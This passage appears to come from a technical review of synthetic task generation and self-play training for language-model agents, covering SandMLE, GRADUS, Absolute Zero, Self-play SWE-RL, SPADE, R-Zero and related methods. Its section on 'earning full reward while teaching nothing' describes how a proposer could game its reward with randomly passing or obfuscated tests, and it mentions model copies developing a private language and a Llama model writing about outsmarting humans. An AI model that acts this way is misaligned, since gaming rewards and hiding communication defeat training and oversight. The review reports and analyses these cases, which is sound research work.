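| Synthetic apps, scored by code | 63 | 73 |

Cao and colleagues emphasise that training on synthetic apps works better than training on real ones, but the difference is two tasks, which is well within chance. The cost saving is much clearer, since they estimate that real apps would cost over $28,000 more per pass through about 1,000 tasks.

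They also trained on 240, 480 and all 969 environments, and success rose with each increase. However, they measured this only on the synthetic evaluation apps, which came from the same generator as the training apps. Training on synthetic apps with code-based rewards added 15 completed tasks on the synthetic evaluation apps but only eight on the real apps. Some of what the model learned may therefore be specific to the generator's apps, and adding environments could help less on real apps.

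### 848 tasks from 60 seeds

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, generated tasks in which an agent must train a predictive model. They started from 60 seed tasks in MLE-bench, a benchmark based on competitions from the website Kaggle. The seed tasks' datasets average about four million samples, so one run of the agent's code takes over three minutes. The synthetic tasks have only 50 to 200 samples each, which cuts a run to about 14 seconds.

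Their pipeline, SandMLE, reduces a seed to its basic structure, such as the type of data and the number of categories, and then moves it to a new domain. A task about classifying animal photographs might become one about damage to roads. The generator invents a hidden rule that determines the correct label,

label = f(features) + noise

For the roads, f might depend on how many pixels lie on an edge. A script creates the data, applies the rule, and sets aside a test set with hidden answers. It also trains several simple models of different strengths, whose scores become the thresholds for bronze, silver and gold medals. The agent earns part of the reward for a valid submission and more for each threshold it passes.

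This produced 848 training tasks. The evaluation used 22 other competitions from the easy part of MLE-bench and 62 tasks from MLE-Dojo, another collection of Kaggle competitions. These tests had real data and new subjects but kept the competition format of the seeds. The MLE-Dojo score compares the agent with human competitors. The training did not use MLE-Agent or AIDE, two programs that manage the model's attempts.

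| Model | Medals in 22 MLE-bench tasks | MLE-Dojo score with MLE-Agent | MLE-Dojo score with AIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3 → 5 | | |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 → 5 | 9.6 → 12.6 | 37.7 → 37.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3 → 6 | 29.1 → 38.6 | 26.0 → 28.7 |

The relative gains in medals, up to 100%, amount to only one to three tasks. Their consistent direction across models and both benchmarks is more convincing. A baseline trained to imitate solutions to the 60 seed tasks by Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model, improved less. But it also used a different training method, so the comparison does not show how much the expansion from 60 tasks to 848 contributed.

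### Raising difficulty and variety

*Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (Huang, Li et al., 2025) surveys how generators make agent tasks harder. A task can be deeper, with a longer sequence of tool calls, or wider, with several goals in one request. It can also branch, so that the right next step depends on an earlier result. The paper treats these static properties separately from difficulty that follows the learner's performance. Generators can also make a task harder without adding steps. SandMLE adds noise, and GUI-GENESIS adds distracting items.

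Changing the customer's name, order or personality gives a new instruction that may need the same actions. Moving a task to a new domain changes more, and a new environment brings new tools and rules. The survey cites evidence that training in different kinds of environments helps even on unfamiliar ones, but warns of diminishing returns from just adding more environments.

Ping, Yang and colleagues (2026) vary difficulty and coverage systematically within one environment. Their method, GRADUS, first has a language model read the environment's policies and code and list the possible outcomes of each action. For cancelling a flight, the entry might be

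booking eligible ⇒ cancel and refund; booking not eligible ⇒ refuse

The generator starts with tasks that test one action, then repeatedly extends them by adding an action whose conditions depend on an earlier one, adding an independent request, or repeating an action over a set, such as all of a customer's bookings. It can then make the request ambiguous or have the customer pressure the agent, without changing the correct outcome. The extensions control difficulty, since an untrained student model's success rate fell from 87% at the first level of extension to 17% at the fifth.

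GRADUS keeps a running list of the combinations of rule and outcome that its tasks already cover, and its generator favours the missing ones. This feedback comes from the dataset, not the learner, so GRADUS is still a fixed generator by the definition here. It covered 1.4 to 2.9 times as many combinations as the methods it was compared with.

In a controlled test, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the tasks and demonstrated solutions for an eight-billion-parameter student. The amount of data was the same for each method, and the student's average success over six groups of tasks was:

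- 39% before training;
- 45% when the writer invented tasks freely;
- 59% with the best of three alternative methods, which explores first and then writes a task to match;
- 76% with GRADUS.

Since the teacher was the same in every case, its ability alone does not explain the difference between methods. But GRADUS also searched harder for good demonstrations, so its lead does not come only from better tasks. Ping and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, using a different writer and a larger student. On a test of handling ambiguous requests, success fell from 60% to 46% without the variations in how customers ask, and to 55% without the extensions that add or repeat actions. The student did not train on the benchmark's own tasks, but it was trained and tested in the same environments. The gains therefore show that it got better at using known rules and tools, and how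 well it would transfer to new ones remains unknown.

### What a generated task must pass

**Solvability.** Running an example solution proves that some sequence of actions reaches the goal, but not that the instruction contains enough information to find that sequence, as the unspecified order in the shop illustrates. GRADUS uses a stricter test, in which a solving agent sees only the conversation and the results of its tools. The task passes if the agent's actions lead to the same final state as the reference solution and satisfy the policy checks.

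Strict tests tend to eliminate hard tasks, because complicated tasks offer more chances for error and the solving agent fails them more often. GRADUS therefore tries to repair a rejected task or find a better demonstration. Medium-hard and hard tasks made up 41% of the tasks accepted in the first round, 75% of those recovered in the second, and 83% of those recovered in the third. With the weaker writer, the full process of searching for solutions and repairing tasks raised a student's success on telecom support from 65% to 75%. Cao and colleagues instead kept the 17.35% of their apps that still failed the test script after five attempts, to match the set of tasks in the real apps.

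**A correct checker.** A checker should accept every correct result and reject the wrong ones. Example solutions and failure cases test it on only a few of each. In SandMLE, an automatic check requires the medal thresholds to be in the right order and the highest to beat the score of random predictions. The lower thresholds do not have to beat that score, so random predictions could in principle earn some of the performance reward.

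Human inspection can find errors that automatic checks miss. Two annotators examined 137 tasks that GRADUS had produced to test strong models. They judged 87.5% of the airline tasks, all of the retail tasks and 90.5% of the in-car assistant tasks correct. A strong model often failed these tasks, and choosing tasks that models fail can also select faulty ones.

**No shortcut.** The simplest shortcut is to do nothing. Zhou, Levine and colleagues found that 40% of the airline tasks in an existing benchmark counted as successes if the agent took no action, and they removed those tasks. Partial rewards can have the same weakness. Cao and colleagues give an example for ordering a burger without onions:

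r = α · 1[burger in cart] + (1 − α) · 1[no onions in cart]

With α = 0.5, an empty cart scores 0.5 because it contains no onions. Running the checker on the starting state, as *Endless Terminals* does, exposes both problems.

**No leakage.** A task can leak its own answer. To prevent this, SandMLE's description lists the public files but omits the hidden answers, and in the online shop the researchers removed order numbers from the instructions so that the agent has to identify the customer and look the order up. The training set can also leak the test. Keeping the two sets separate prevents direct copying, but the model that writes the tasks may have been trained on the benchmark, and it could then reproduce test items even when none of the seeds comes from the test. Wang and colleagues left newer versions of InstructGPT out of one comparison because OpenAI had probably trained them on data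 that included the test tasks.

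## Training a model to propose tasks that a program can check

A fixed generator produces the same kinds of task however much the learner improves. Some systems also train the generator, rewarding it for tasks that suit the current learner. The *proposer* writes tasks and the *solver* attempts them, and often one model plays both roles under different prompts. A proposer that also determined the correct answers could earn reward for nonsense, so many of these systems use a program to determine them by running code or inspecting the state of the environment.

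### Self-invented tasks before language models

Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, described a problem solver that goes on inventing tasks for itself. A search generates pairs, each consisting of a new task and a modified solver, and accepts the first pair that meets three conditions:

- the old solver cannot do the new task;
- the modified solver can;
- the modified solver can still do every task accepted earlier.

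The search favours pairs that are short to describe and quick to check, so it tends to find the simplest task the solver cannot yet do. The new task may also be to do an old one with less time or memory, in which case Schmidhuber suggests requiring a minimum saving to avoid a long series of tiny improvements. Checking the third condition often takes most of the computation, because a changed solver may have forgotten any of its earlier skills. A solver built from separate modules needs less retesting, since a change to one module affects only the tasks that use it.

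Liu and colleagues credit Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues with formalising the two roles in 2017 as *asymmetric self-play*. One agent sets challenges and another solves them, so the designer has to specify what counts as a good challenge. This isn't necessary when a program plays chess against itself, because both sides have the same aim and the rules decide who wins. Language-model systems usually reward challenges that the solver solves only some of the time, a loose version of Schmidhuber's first two conditions. Their rewards do not include the third condition, so they don't guarantee that the model keeps its old skills.

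### Absolute Zero

*Absolute Zero* builds its tasks from three parts: a program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input. Take a program that returns the second-largest number in a list, with the input [3, 9, 4] and the output 4. Each type of task hides a different part:

- In *deduction*, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In *abduction*, it sees the program and the output and has to find a suitable input. The checker runs the program on the solver's answer, so [4, 7] is as good as the original list.
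- In *induction*, it sees some input–output pairs and a short description, and writes the program. Other pairs stay hidden for the test, which discourages programs that merely list the known answers.

A training step works as follows:

1. As proposer, the model sees several earlier tasks and writes a different one. For deduction and abduction, it writes a program and an input. For induction, it takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description.
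2. Python runs the program. The task is valid if the program finishes without an error, avoids a list of risky packages and gives the same output twice. That output becomes the answer key.
3. As solver, the same model attempts the valid tasks, and Python marks its answers.
4. A single update trains both roles. It compares each reward with the average for the same role and task type, which gives six separate averages.

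If s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1,  r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1

The model receives a penalty for invalid proposals. The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. They describe this as training with zero data, which is true of this stage, but the model had already learned from large amounts of human text and code.

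The table shows the average of each model's scores on programming and mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 40.1 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 |

The larger Coder models gained more. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rose from 23.9 to 39.1 although it had practised only on code.

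The researchers emphasise that this model scored 50.4, while the best comparable model trained on human-written problems scored 48.6. But that second model started from the general Qwen2.5-7B, and *Absolute Zero* reached only 46.8 from the same starting point. Training on human-written problems also gave a slightly better score with Llama3.1-8B, at 20.5. Among models that started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, self-play's 50.4 was well ahead of the best alternative, which scored 44.3. Self-proposed tasks can therefore compete with human-written ones, but which works better depends on the starting model.

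The researchers also tested Qwen2.5-7B with parts of the method removed. The score was 43.3 when they trained on deduction alone and 43.8 when the proposer did not see earlier tasks. Training only the solver role gave 45.4, so about 80% of the total gain did not depend on rewarding the proposer. In that variant the proposer still changed during training, because it shares its parameters with the solver.

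During training, the Llama model occasionally wrote worrying passages in its reasoning. In one, it wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers called this an "uh-oh moment" and concluded that self-improving systems need oversight even when people no longer write the tasks. These few passages cannot show whether self-play caused them or whether they would have affected the model's actions.

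### Later analysis of Absolute Zero

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, studied Coder models with three and seven billion parameters. The proposer's questions got harder during training. In a sample of 800 deduction questions from different stages, models solved the later ones less often and wrote longer answers to them.

Chae and colleagues also trained a version with a frozen proposer, in which the model received no updates from the proposer role. The model's *entropy*, a measure of how varied its outputs are, fell more slowly than in the standard version. They suggest that updates from two roles double the pressure on the model to narrow its outputs. They do not report this version's accuracy, so it is unclear whether the extra variety helped.

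In another test, a problem counted as solved if at least one of k attempts was right. Self-play improved this score for small k, but for large k the original model did better, though not significantly. This suggests that training mostly made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve occasionally. Chae and colleagues also prove that self-play cannot produce a solution that the original model gives zero probability. The proof assumes that training reweights the answers to each prompt separately. But a real network shares its parameters across prompts, so practice on one problem can also change its answers to another.

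Chae and colleagues call the proposer the critical component because it supplies varied and increasingly difficult questions. In the original ablation, rewarding the proposer added only 1.4 points, which supports a weaker conclusion.

### Planting and repairing bugs in real software

Short Python programs can teach a model about Python, but they contain little of the knowledge built into large software projects. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, therefore had a model plant bugs in real projects and then repair them. The model gets each project with its dependencies installed, but without bug reports or instructions for running the tests. As proposer, it explores the project and submits a *bug artifact* made up of five files:

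- a script that runs the tests;
- a list of test files to restore before marking a repair;
- a program that turns the test output into a pass or fail for each test;
- a patch, or set of changes, that puts the bug into the code;
- a second patch that removes or weakens tests so that the bug goes unnoticed.

The solver receives the code with both patches applied. Its instructions are the second patch in reverse, which shows the missing tests that the repaired code must pass. It never sees a description of the bug in ordinary language. The system also deletes the project's version history so that the solver can't look up the original code there.

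Before the solver sees a bug, the system runs several *consistency checks*. Enough tests must pass on the original code, and enough of them must fail once the bug is in place. The second patch must hide at least some of those failures. Finally, the system restores each changed file on its own, and at least one failing test must pass each time. This last check ensures that every changed file contributes to the bug, but it also rejects some realistic bugs, such as those where no failing test passes until the solver has repaired two files together.

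When a repair fails, the resulting code can be used to start a new task, which Wei and colleagues call a *higher-order bug*. It combines the planted bug with the solver's own mistakes, so it resembles the errors that developers make by accident. The system stops at second-order bugs because further rounds would increasingly repeat existing ones.

The starting model was a 32-billion-parameter version of Meta's Code World Model that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning. After 150 training steps, its solve rate had risen by 10.4 percentage points on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 points on the 731 in SWE-Bench Pro. Both benchmarks describe real software problems in ordinary language, so the skill carried over to a form of task that self-play had not included.

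Wei and colleagues trained a comparison model in the same software environments with the same settings, but with human-written or human-checked bug reports and tests. The self-play model scored higher than this one on both benchmarks throughout training. They plot the lead but don't state its size, and they put the typical standard error of a comparison on SWE-bench Verified at about two points.

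They also trained a model only to repair bugs, using valid, solvable bugs from earlier self-play runs. This model did worse than the one trained with full self-play, which they attribute partly to the lack of an evolving supply of bugs. But the full self-play model had also practised planting bugs, which involves finding tests, running them and understanding how the project works, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of new bugs from the benefit of this extra practice. Training only to plant bugs made the model worse at repairing them.

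The instructions for planting bugs also affected how much the solver learned. When the prompt only asked for a bug, the proposer made trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and the solver learned least. Asking the proposer to remove substantial pieces of code worked better. Mixing this request with one to undo past changes to the project worked best.

By contrast, adding the solve rate to the proposer's reward improved results only slightly over a reward based only on passing the consistency checks. Wei and colleagues suggest that the solve rate, a single noisy number, gives the proposer little information about what made a bug easy or hard. As in *Absolute Zero*, the proposer and solver share parameters, so even a proposer rewarded only for passing the checks changed as the solver learned.

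### The solve rate that each reward favours

For valid bugs, Wei and colleagues use a version of *Absolute Zero*'s reward:

r = 1 − (1 + α)s if 0 < s < 1,  r = −α if s = 0 or s = 1

with α = 0.8. An invalid bug earns −1. The table compares this with the original reward and with a triangular one, r = 1 − 2|s − 0.5|, which Chae and colleagues also tested.

| Successes in eight attempts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
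|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Absolute Zero* | 0 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Self-play SWE-RL | −0.80 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.10 | −0.35 | −0.80 |
| Triangular | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

The first reward is highest for one success in eight, but a proposer should not aim for a true solve rate of one in eight. At that rate the solver fails all eight attempts 34% of the time, and the proposer then earns nothing. If p is the true solve rate, the expected reward is

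(1 − p) − (1 − p)^8

The first term is the average of 1 − s. The second removes the reward of 1 that this formula would otherwise pay when every attempt fails. Setting the derivative to zero gives 8(1 − p)^7 = 1, so

p = 1 − 8^(−1/7) ≈ 0.26

The Self-play SWE-RL reward for a valid bug is (1 + α) times the *Absolute Zero* reward, minus α. For any positive α, this rescaling doesn't move the maximum, so the best solve rate is again about 0.26. Wei and colleagues put it at around 0.2 on their plotted curve. α still affects how much lower the reward is for an invalid bug than for a valid one that the solver always or never repairs.

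The solve rate that maximizes the proposer's expected reward falls from about 0.37 with four attempts to 0.17 with 16 and 0.11 with 32, because more attempts make it more likely that a hard task is solved at least once. Expected reward also falls fairly slowly on either side of the maximum. With eight attempts, tasks with true solve rates of 0.1 and 0.5 still earn more than 70% of the maximum, which helps to explain why the solve rate guided the proposer so weakly.

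The triangular reward is highest at p = 0.5, where learnability is also highest. But in Chae and colleagues' test, switching *Absolute Zero* to this reward lowered its final validation accuracy by 2%. This may be because *Absolute Zero* compares each answer with the average for its task type, whereas GRPO compares it with other answers to the same prompt. In *Absolute Zero*, a task that the solver always fails can therefore still affect the update, so a mix of successes and failures on each task matters less.

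### Earning full reward while teaching nothing

A proposer that can identify which solve rate earns the most reward could produce that rate artificially. Wei and colleagues describe a test that passes at random with probability p, whatever the solver does. If p equals that rate, the proposer earns its maximum reward on every such task, but the solver has nothing to learn from it.

Requiring the test to give the same result every time does not close this loophole. The test can calculate a number from the text of the submitted code and pass only if the number is below a threshold. The same code always gets the same result, but different repairs pass or fail as if by chance. If the original code has to pass, the proposer can write an exception for it into the test. If the proposer can't change the tests, it can hide the same trick in the project and make all the code too obscure for the solver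 to find the trick.

A similar trick would work in *Absolute Zero*. The proposer could write a deterministic program that scrambles its input through a long calculation and returns a number from 0 to 3. A solver that cannot follow the calculation would guess correctly 25% of the time, which is almost exactly the solve rate that earns the proposer the most reward.

Wei and colleagues also describe a "tunnel-vision" proposer, whose tasks are genuine but all of one kind. If the solver gets a certain multiplication right 76% of the time, a task that chains five of them together has a solve rate of about 25%. Once the solver reaches 90%, the proposer can lengthen the chain to 13 and get the same solve rate. The solver keeps practising multiplication and learns nothing else, while the proposer's reward stays near its maximum.

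They propose three precautions:

- Base the tasks on large and varied collections of real code or documents.
- Keep the proposer close to its original instructions, and stop self-play before it discovers such strategies.
- Do not rely on self-play to improve ordinary language without continued training on human language, because two copies of a model can settle on a private way of communicating.

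The second precaution limits how far self-play can go. In chess, more self-play keeps exposing weaknesses, but a proposer with a flawed reward may become less useful as it gets better at maximising that reward. The argument is theoretical, and Wei and colleagues note that a model with no awareness of its training setup might never find these strategies.

### SPADE and the value of a hint

Liu and colleagues reward the proposer partly for tasks on which a hint would help. In their SPADE (August 2026), one model writes complete environments as Python code and then acts in them. Each environment has one function that starts an episode and another that carries out an action and returns the result and any reward. In a word game, for example, the first function would choose a secret word, and the second would mark the letters of each guess. The same format can describe a single question or a long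 series of tool calls.

The proposer also writes a hint of a few sentences, which may explain a strategy but must not give the answer. The solver plays 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it, and the hint gap is

g = average return with the hint − average return without it

The gap is small when the solver has mastered the task or fails even with the hint. This measure adapts minimax regret, using the hinted solver in place of a stronger second learner. If a test passes at random, the average gap is zero because no strategy changes the odds.

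A proposer could still create a gap by leaving essential information out of the task and putting it in the hint. The training reward limits this because it gives more weight to the solve rate without the hint:

r = 0.4 · (scaled gap, never below 0) + 0.6 · (difficulty score)

The difficulty score is highest for solve rates between 40% and 60% and falls off on either side.

Two other components influence what the proposer writes. *Corpus grounding* adds a document from a collection of 15,000 to each prompt. The documents cover mathematics and science when the task is a game, and code when it is tool use. A *memory* stores earlier environments with their hint gaps, and the proposer builds variations on those with large gaps.

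Execution is a weaker check here than in *Absolute Zero*. Running an environment shows that its code works, but the proposer also wrote the code that assigns the reward, which may not match the instructions. For tool use, SPADE tests the success conditions under several random starts, and a language model checks that the tools can meet those conditions.

The table shows average scores on eight held-out benchmarks after training on games. "Own fixed pool" means environments that the same starting model wrote before training. RLVE, the set of hand-built environments, adjusts its difficulty levels but adds no new environments.

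| Model size | Untrained | Own fixed pool | RLVE | SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 38.9 | 39.9 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| 8 billion | 49.8 | 51.0 | 53.8 | 55.5 |
| 30 billion | 50.2 | 51.4 | 53.0 | 58.3 |

SPADE's lead over RLVE grew with model size, from 1.6 points to 5.3. This was partly because RLVE did badly at the largest size, where it lowered the score on the 2025 AIME from 61.5% to 56.9%. SPADE's gains were largest on four sets of generated puzzles, which resemble its training games. For the 30-billion-parameter model, scores rose by an average of 13.2 points on these puzzles and 2.9 points on the other four benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science and programming.

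In separate runs on tool use, the average score on three benchmarks rose by 7.7 points for the smallest model, 6.2 for the middle one and 7.7 for the largest. Liu and colleagues did not train a fixed-pool baseline for tool use, so these gains do not show that adaptation helped.

### Which parts of SPADE matter

Liu and colleagues removed or replaced parts of SPADE and trained the 30-billion-parameter model, again on games. The table shows results for the best checkpoint of each run.

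| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |
| Different proposer reward | 55.9 |
| Two categories of skill instead of six | 53.7 |
| No corpus grounding | 53.5 |
| No memory | 53.2 |
| Fixed pool written by GPT-5.5, with corpus grounding | 53.0 |
| Untrained model | 50.2 |
| No proposer training and no memory | 40.5 |

The alternative reward measures how far the solver's result on an environment differs from its recent average for the same skill, in either direction. An environment that the solver always wins can therefore score as highly as one it always loses. Training with this reward still achieved about 70% of SPADE's gain, without any hinted attempts.

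Without corpus grounding, the proposer collapsed much as the tunnel-vision argument predicts, and at one point wrote the same rotating maze 41 times in a row. This version produced four effectively distinct environments per hundred, compared with 68 for the full method. The version with neither proposer training nor memory kept its corpus and was just as varied, at 70 per hundred, but it had the worst result, so variety alone was not enough.

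That version differs from the one without memory only in proposer training, which suggests that this training added 12.7 points. But training on the untrained proposer's environments left the solver 9.7 points worse than before, while the fixed pool that the same model wrote before training began had raised the score slightly. Perhaps training the solver gradually damaged the model's ability to write good environments, and proposer training prevented this. If so, some of the 12.7 points come from preventing damage that could not affect a fixed pool.

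The GPT-5.5 pool scored 53.0, about the same as a trained proposer without memory (53.2), so a strong writer can make up for some lack of adaptation. Full SPADE did better than both, but it differs from the GPT-5.5 version in the writer, the memory and the use of new environments during training. No version removes only proposer training from the full method, so the separate contribution of that training is unknown.

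Results from the smaller models also raise doubts about the hint gap. For the models with four and eight billion parameters, the average gap was negative for long periods, meaning that hints tended to mislead the solver. Both models still improved, so the difficulty score may have guided training more than the hint gap did.

### Reward for partial progress

When a task takes many steps, every attempt may fail and GRPO gets no signal. In *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026), the proposer creates checkpoints while it builds the task. It first explores an environment, such as a simulated household or a set of everyday apps, and states a goal. It then carries out the task itself, marking subtasks as it completes them. The system saves the environment's state after each subtask and at the end.

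The solver starts from the same initial state and sees only the final instruction. It earns 1 if it reaches the saved final state, and otherwise the share of subtasks that it completed. The proposer's reward is

r = 1 − |2s − 1| + w_sub · K + w_div · D

where s is the solve rate, K the number of subtasks and D the number of different kinds of action the proposer used. The first term is the triangular reward.

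Partial rewards help whenever failed attempts get different distances. Suppose that all eight attempts at a task fail. With all-or-nothing rewards, the group certainly has zero variance. If each failed attempt has a 70% chance of completing no subtasks and a 30% chance of completing one, the probability of zero variance is

0.7^8 + 0.3^8 ≈ 6%

On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, a model with 30 billion parameters improved from 25.2% to 59.7%. Reinforcement learning on human-written tasks reached 62.7%. In an ablation, training with a proposer that wrote tasks without exploring reached only 29.5%. Letting the proposer explore and carry out its own tasks raised this to 45.8%, and adding subtasks raised it to 59.7%. Adding subtasks changes both the tasks and the solver's reward, so the ablation does not isolate the effect of partial rewards.

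In AppWorld, a larger share of the proposer's actions contributed to the final task when it used subtasks, even though rewarding every subtask could encourage it to add pointless ones. The solver also benefited most on the most complicated tasks, where all-or-nothing rewards give the least information.

### Adapting the tasks without training a proposer

A task distribution can follow the learner even if the model that writes the tasks never changes. Deng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*, start from the usual aim of proposer training, which is to find tasks x with a high score r(x) without moving too far from an original distribution π_0(x). The best distribution for this aim has a known formula:

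q(x) ∝ π_0(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

A small β concentrates practice on the highest-scoring tasks, and a large β keeps q close to π_0. The score depends on the current solver, so q changes as the solver learns.

The formula does not provide a practical way to draw tasks from q, so the method (DEO) approximates it:

1. A frozen language model writes 2,000 tasks.
2. It proposes a modified version of each, for example with an extra condition.
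3. The current solver attempts the new version several times to estimate its score.
4. The new version replaces the old one with probability min(1, exp((r_new − r_old)/β)).

A new version of a task always replaces the old one if its score is higher, and does so with 37% probability if its score is lower by β. This lets the search move away from a task that is only slightly better than its neighbours. After up to five proposed changes per task, the solver trains on the resulting tasks, and the next round begins.

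In the experiments, the score is higher for mathematics problems on which the solver's answers partly disagree. With a four-billion-parameter model, 69% of the problems from three rounds were in the target range, compared with 51% when the frozen model wrote tasks without the search. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 47.6% with the search and 45.7% without it. The gains for two other models were 0.8 and 1.8 points. The search needs extra solver attempts, so the compared runs did not use equal compute.

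DEO scored 0.7 to 2.4 points higher than R-Zero, which trains its proposer, and took 52% to 61% less time. Deng and colleagues could also use a commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to write and modify the tasks, even though they could not change its parameters. With those tasks, the four-billion-parameter solver scored 49.6%.

The procedure would work with scores from a program, but these experiments used a majority vote of the solver's own attempts as the correct answer. A high score could therefore also mean that a problem was ambiguous or impossible.

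## Training on self-proposed tasks without checked answers

A program can run Python code and return its output, but it usually cannot solve a mathematics problem that a model has invented in ordinary language. An essay or a research plan has no single right answer. Some self-play systems therefore reward the solver when its attempts at the same problem agree. Others train a judge or take the answers from documents.

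### A vote in place of an answer key

In R-Zero, Huang and colleagues train the proposer (their Challenger) and the solver in turn. One round works as follows:

1. The proposer writes questions, and the frozen solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the label. If p̂ is the share of answers that match it, the proposer earns the triangular reward, 1 − 2|p̂ − 0.5|, minus a penalty if the question's wording resembles others in the batch. The total never falls below zero.
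2. The trained proposer writes 8,000 questions. The system keeps those on which three to seven of the solver's ten answers match the label.
3. The solver trains on these questions for 15 steps with GRPO. It earns 1 for an answer that matches the label and 0 for any other.

In this reward, p̂ measures how often the solver's answers agree with the label, not how often they are correct. When p̂ is one half, the true solve rate is also one half if the label is right, but it could be anywhere from zero to one half if the label is wrong.

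Training on the majority answer can still improve the solver. Suppose the solver gives only two answers to a question and is right 60% of the time. A vote over 11 attempts then picks the right answer 75% of the time, and a vote over 101 attempts does so about 98% of the time. Training on the result makes the solver give its usual answer more consistently, which helps wherever that answer is right. But if the solver is right only 40% of the time, the vote picks the wrong answer at those same rates, so adding attempts makes a wrong label more likely.

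For example, the proposer might generate a question about how much a price changes overall if it rises by 20% and then falls by 20%. The correct answer is a fall of 4%. Suppose six of the solver's ten answers are "no change", three are a fall of 4%, and one is a fall of 20%. The majority answer, "no change", becomes the label. With 60% agreement, the proposer gets a reward of 0.8 before any penalty, and the question passes the filter. If the answers divide the same way during training, each "no change" gets an advantage of +0.77 and each correct answer gets −1.16. The update makes the mistake more common, so the wrong answer is likely to have a larger majority in the next vote on a similar question.

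The filter removes some bad questions, because very low agreement often means a question is ambiguous. Without the filter, the average score on general reasoning fell from 31.2% to 26.7%, barely above the untrained model's 26.3%. But the filter cannot distinguish a hard question with a correct label from the price question above.

### Early gains and later decline

Huang and colleagues trained models of three sizes for four rounds. The table shows their average scores on mathematics benchmarks.

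| Solver steps | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.8% | 32.7% | 42.6% |
| 15 | 27.4% | 39.2% | 48.1% |
| 30 | 27.2% | 39.2% | 48.4% |
| 45 | 25.1% | 37.0% | 49.1% |
| 60 | 25.2% | 38.3% | 46.5% |

Nearly all of the improvement came in the first round. Larger models began to decline later, but after four rounds every model was still well above its starting point. With questions from an untrained proposer, the four-billion-parameter model still achieved about a third of the full method's gain, and an eight-billion-parameter model about two thirds.

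VentureBeat reported that as the questions became harder, the share of correct labels fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third, judged against a stronger model's answers. The four-billion-parameter model still reached its best score in the third round, so a solver can keep improving for a while even when many of its labels are wrong. The fall in label accuracy therefore doesn't by itself explain when the solver's performance begins to decline.

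*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al.) reports the same rise and fall across methods that use the model's own signals as the reward. It attributes the early gains to a match between confidence and correctness that the model had before this training, and describes collapse as inevitable once that match breaks down. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu et al.) calls the failure a "self-consistent illusion", in which the answers agree with one another but are wrong.

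Zhu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Tempo-Zero*, measured how often a vote would have been wrong in a setting where the right answers were known. Their system writes programs that render short videos, such as a shell game with moving cups, and the program's record of events supplies the answer to each multiple-choice question. They examined 7,420 groups of eight attempts, and the majority answer was wrong in 52.5% of them:

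- In 26.3% of all groups, at least one attempt was correct but lost the vote.
- In 14.8%, all eight attempts agreed on the same wrong option.
- In the remaining 11.4%, the attempts disagreed but none was correct.

R-Zero's filter would discard the unanimous groups as too easy, whereas a filter that keeps only high-agreement answers would train on them. Of the two main models, the larger had 48.2% wrong labels and the smaller had 56.8%. Both error rates are much higher than R-Zero's, probably because the questions were hard for the models. On held-out videos, the larger model's accuracy was only 25.9% at the start and 42.8% at the end. Zhu and colleagues counted the labels that a vote would have produced but did not train a model on them, so the count shows how unreliable votes can be but not how much training on those labels would have hurt the model.

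### Checking the task or checking the answer

R-Zero has no outside check on its questions or its answers, so its decline does not show which missing check matters more. Pu and colleagues separated the effects of the two in *Survive or Collapse*. Their main task is the deduction task from *Absolute Zero*, in which the solver predicts a Python program's output. All runs started from Qwen3-4B-Base and used GRPO, with one model both proposing and solving the tasks.

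Three parts of the system can be switched independently:

- **The gate**, when on, admits only programs that pass the repeated-run test. When it is off, any response in a readable format enters the training pool.
- **The solver's reward** is either *grounded* or *intrinsic*. A grounded reward is 1 if the answer matches the program's real output and 0 otherwise. An intrinsic reward is the share of the 16 attempts in the group that give the same answer, so an answer that ten attempts share earns 10/16, right or wrong.
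- **The proposer's reward** is 1 minus the solver's success rate over eight new attempts. The grounded version measures success against the real output, and the intrinsic version against the output that the proposer itself claimed.

They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language with 15 operators, such as addition and maximum, and two integer variables. Every valid expression evaluates to exactly one integer, and the model had never been trained on the language before this experiment. The table shows final accuracy on held-out problems. Before training, the model scored about 0.14 on Python and 0.53 on the artificial language.

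| Gate | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Grounded | Intrinsic | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Intrinsic | Grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Grounded | Intrinsic | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | 0.007 | 0.18 |

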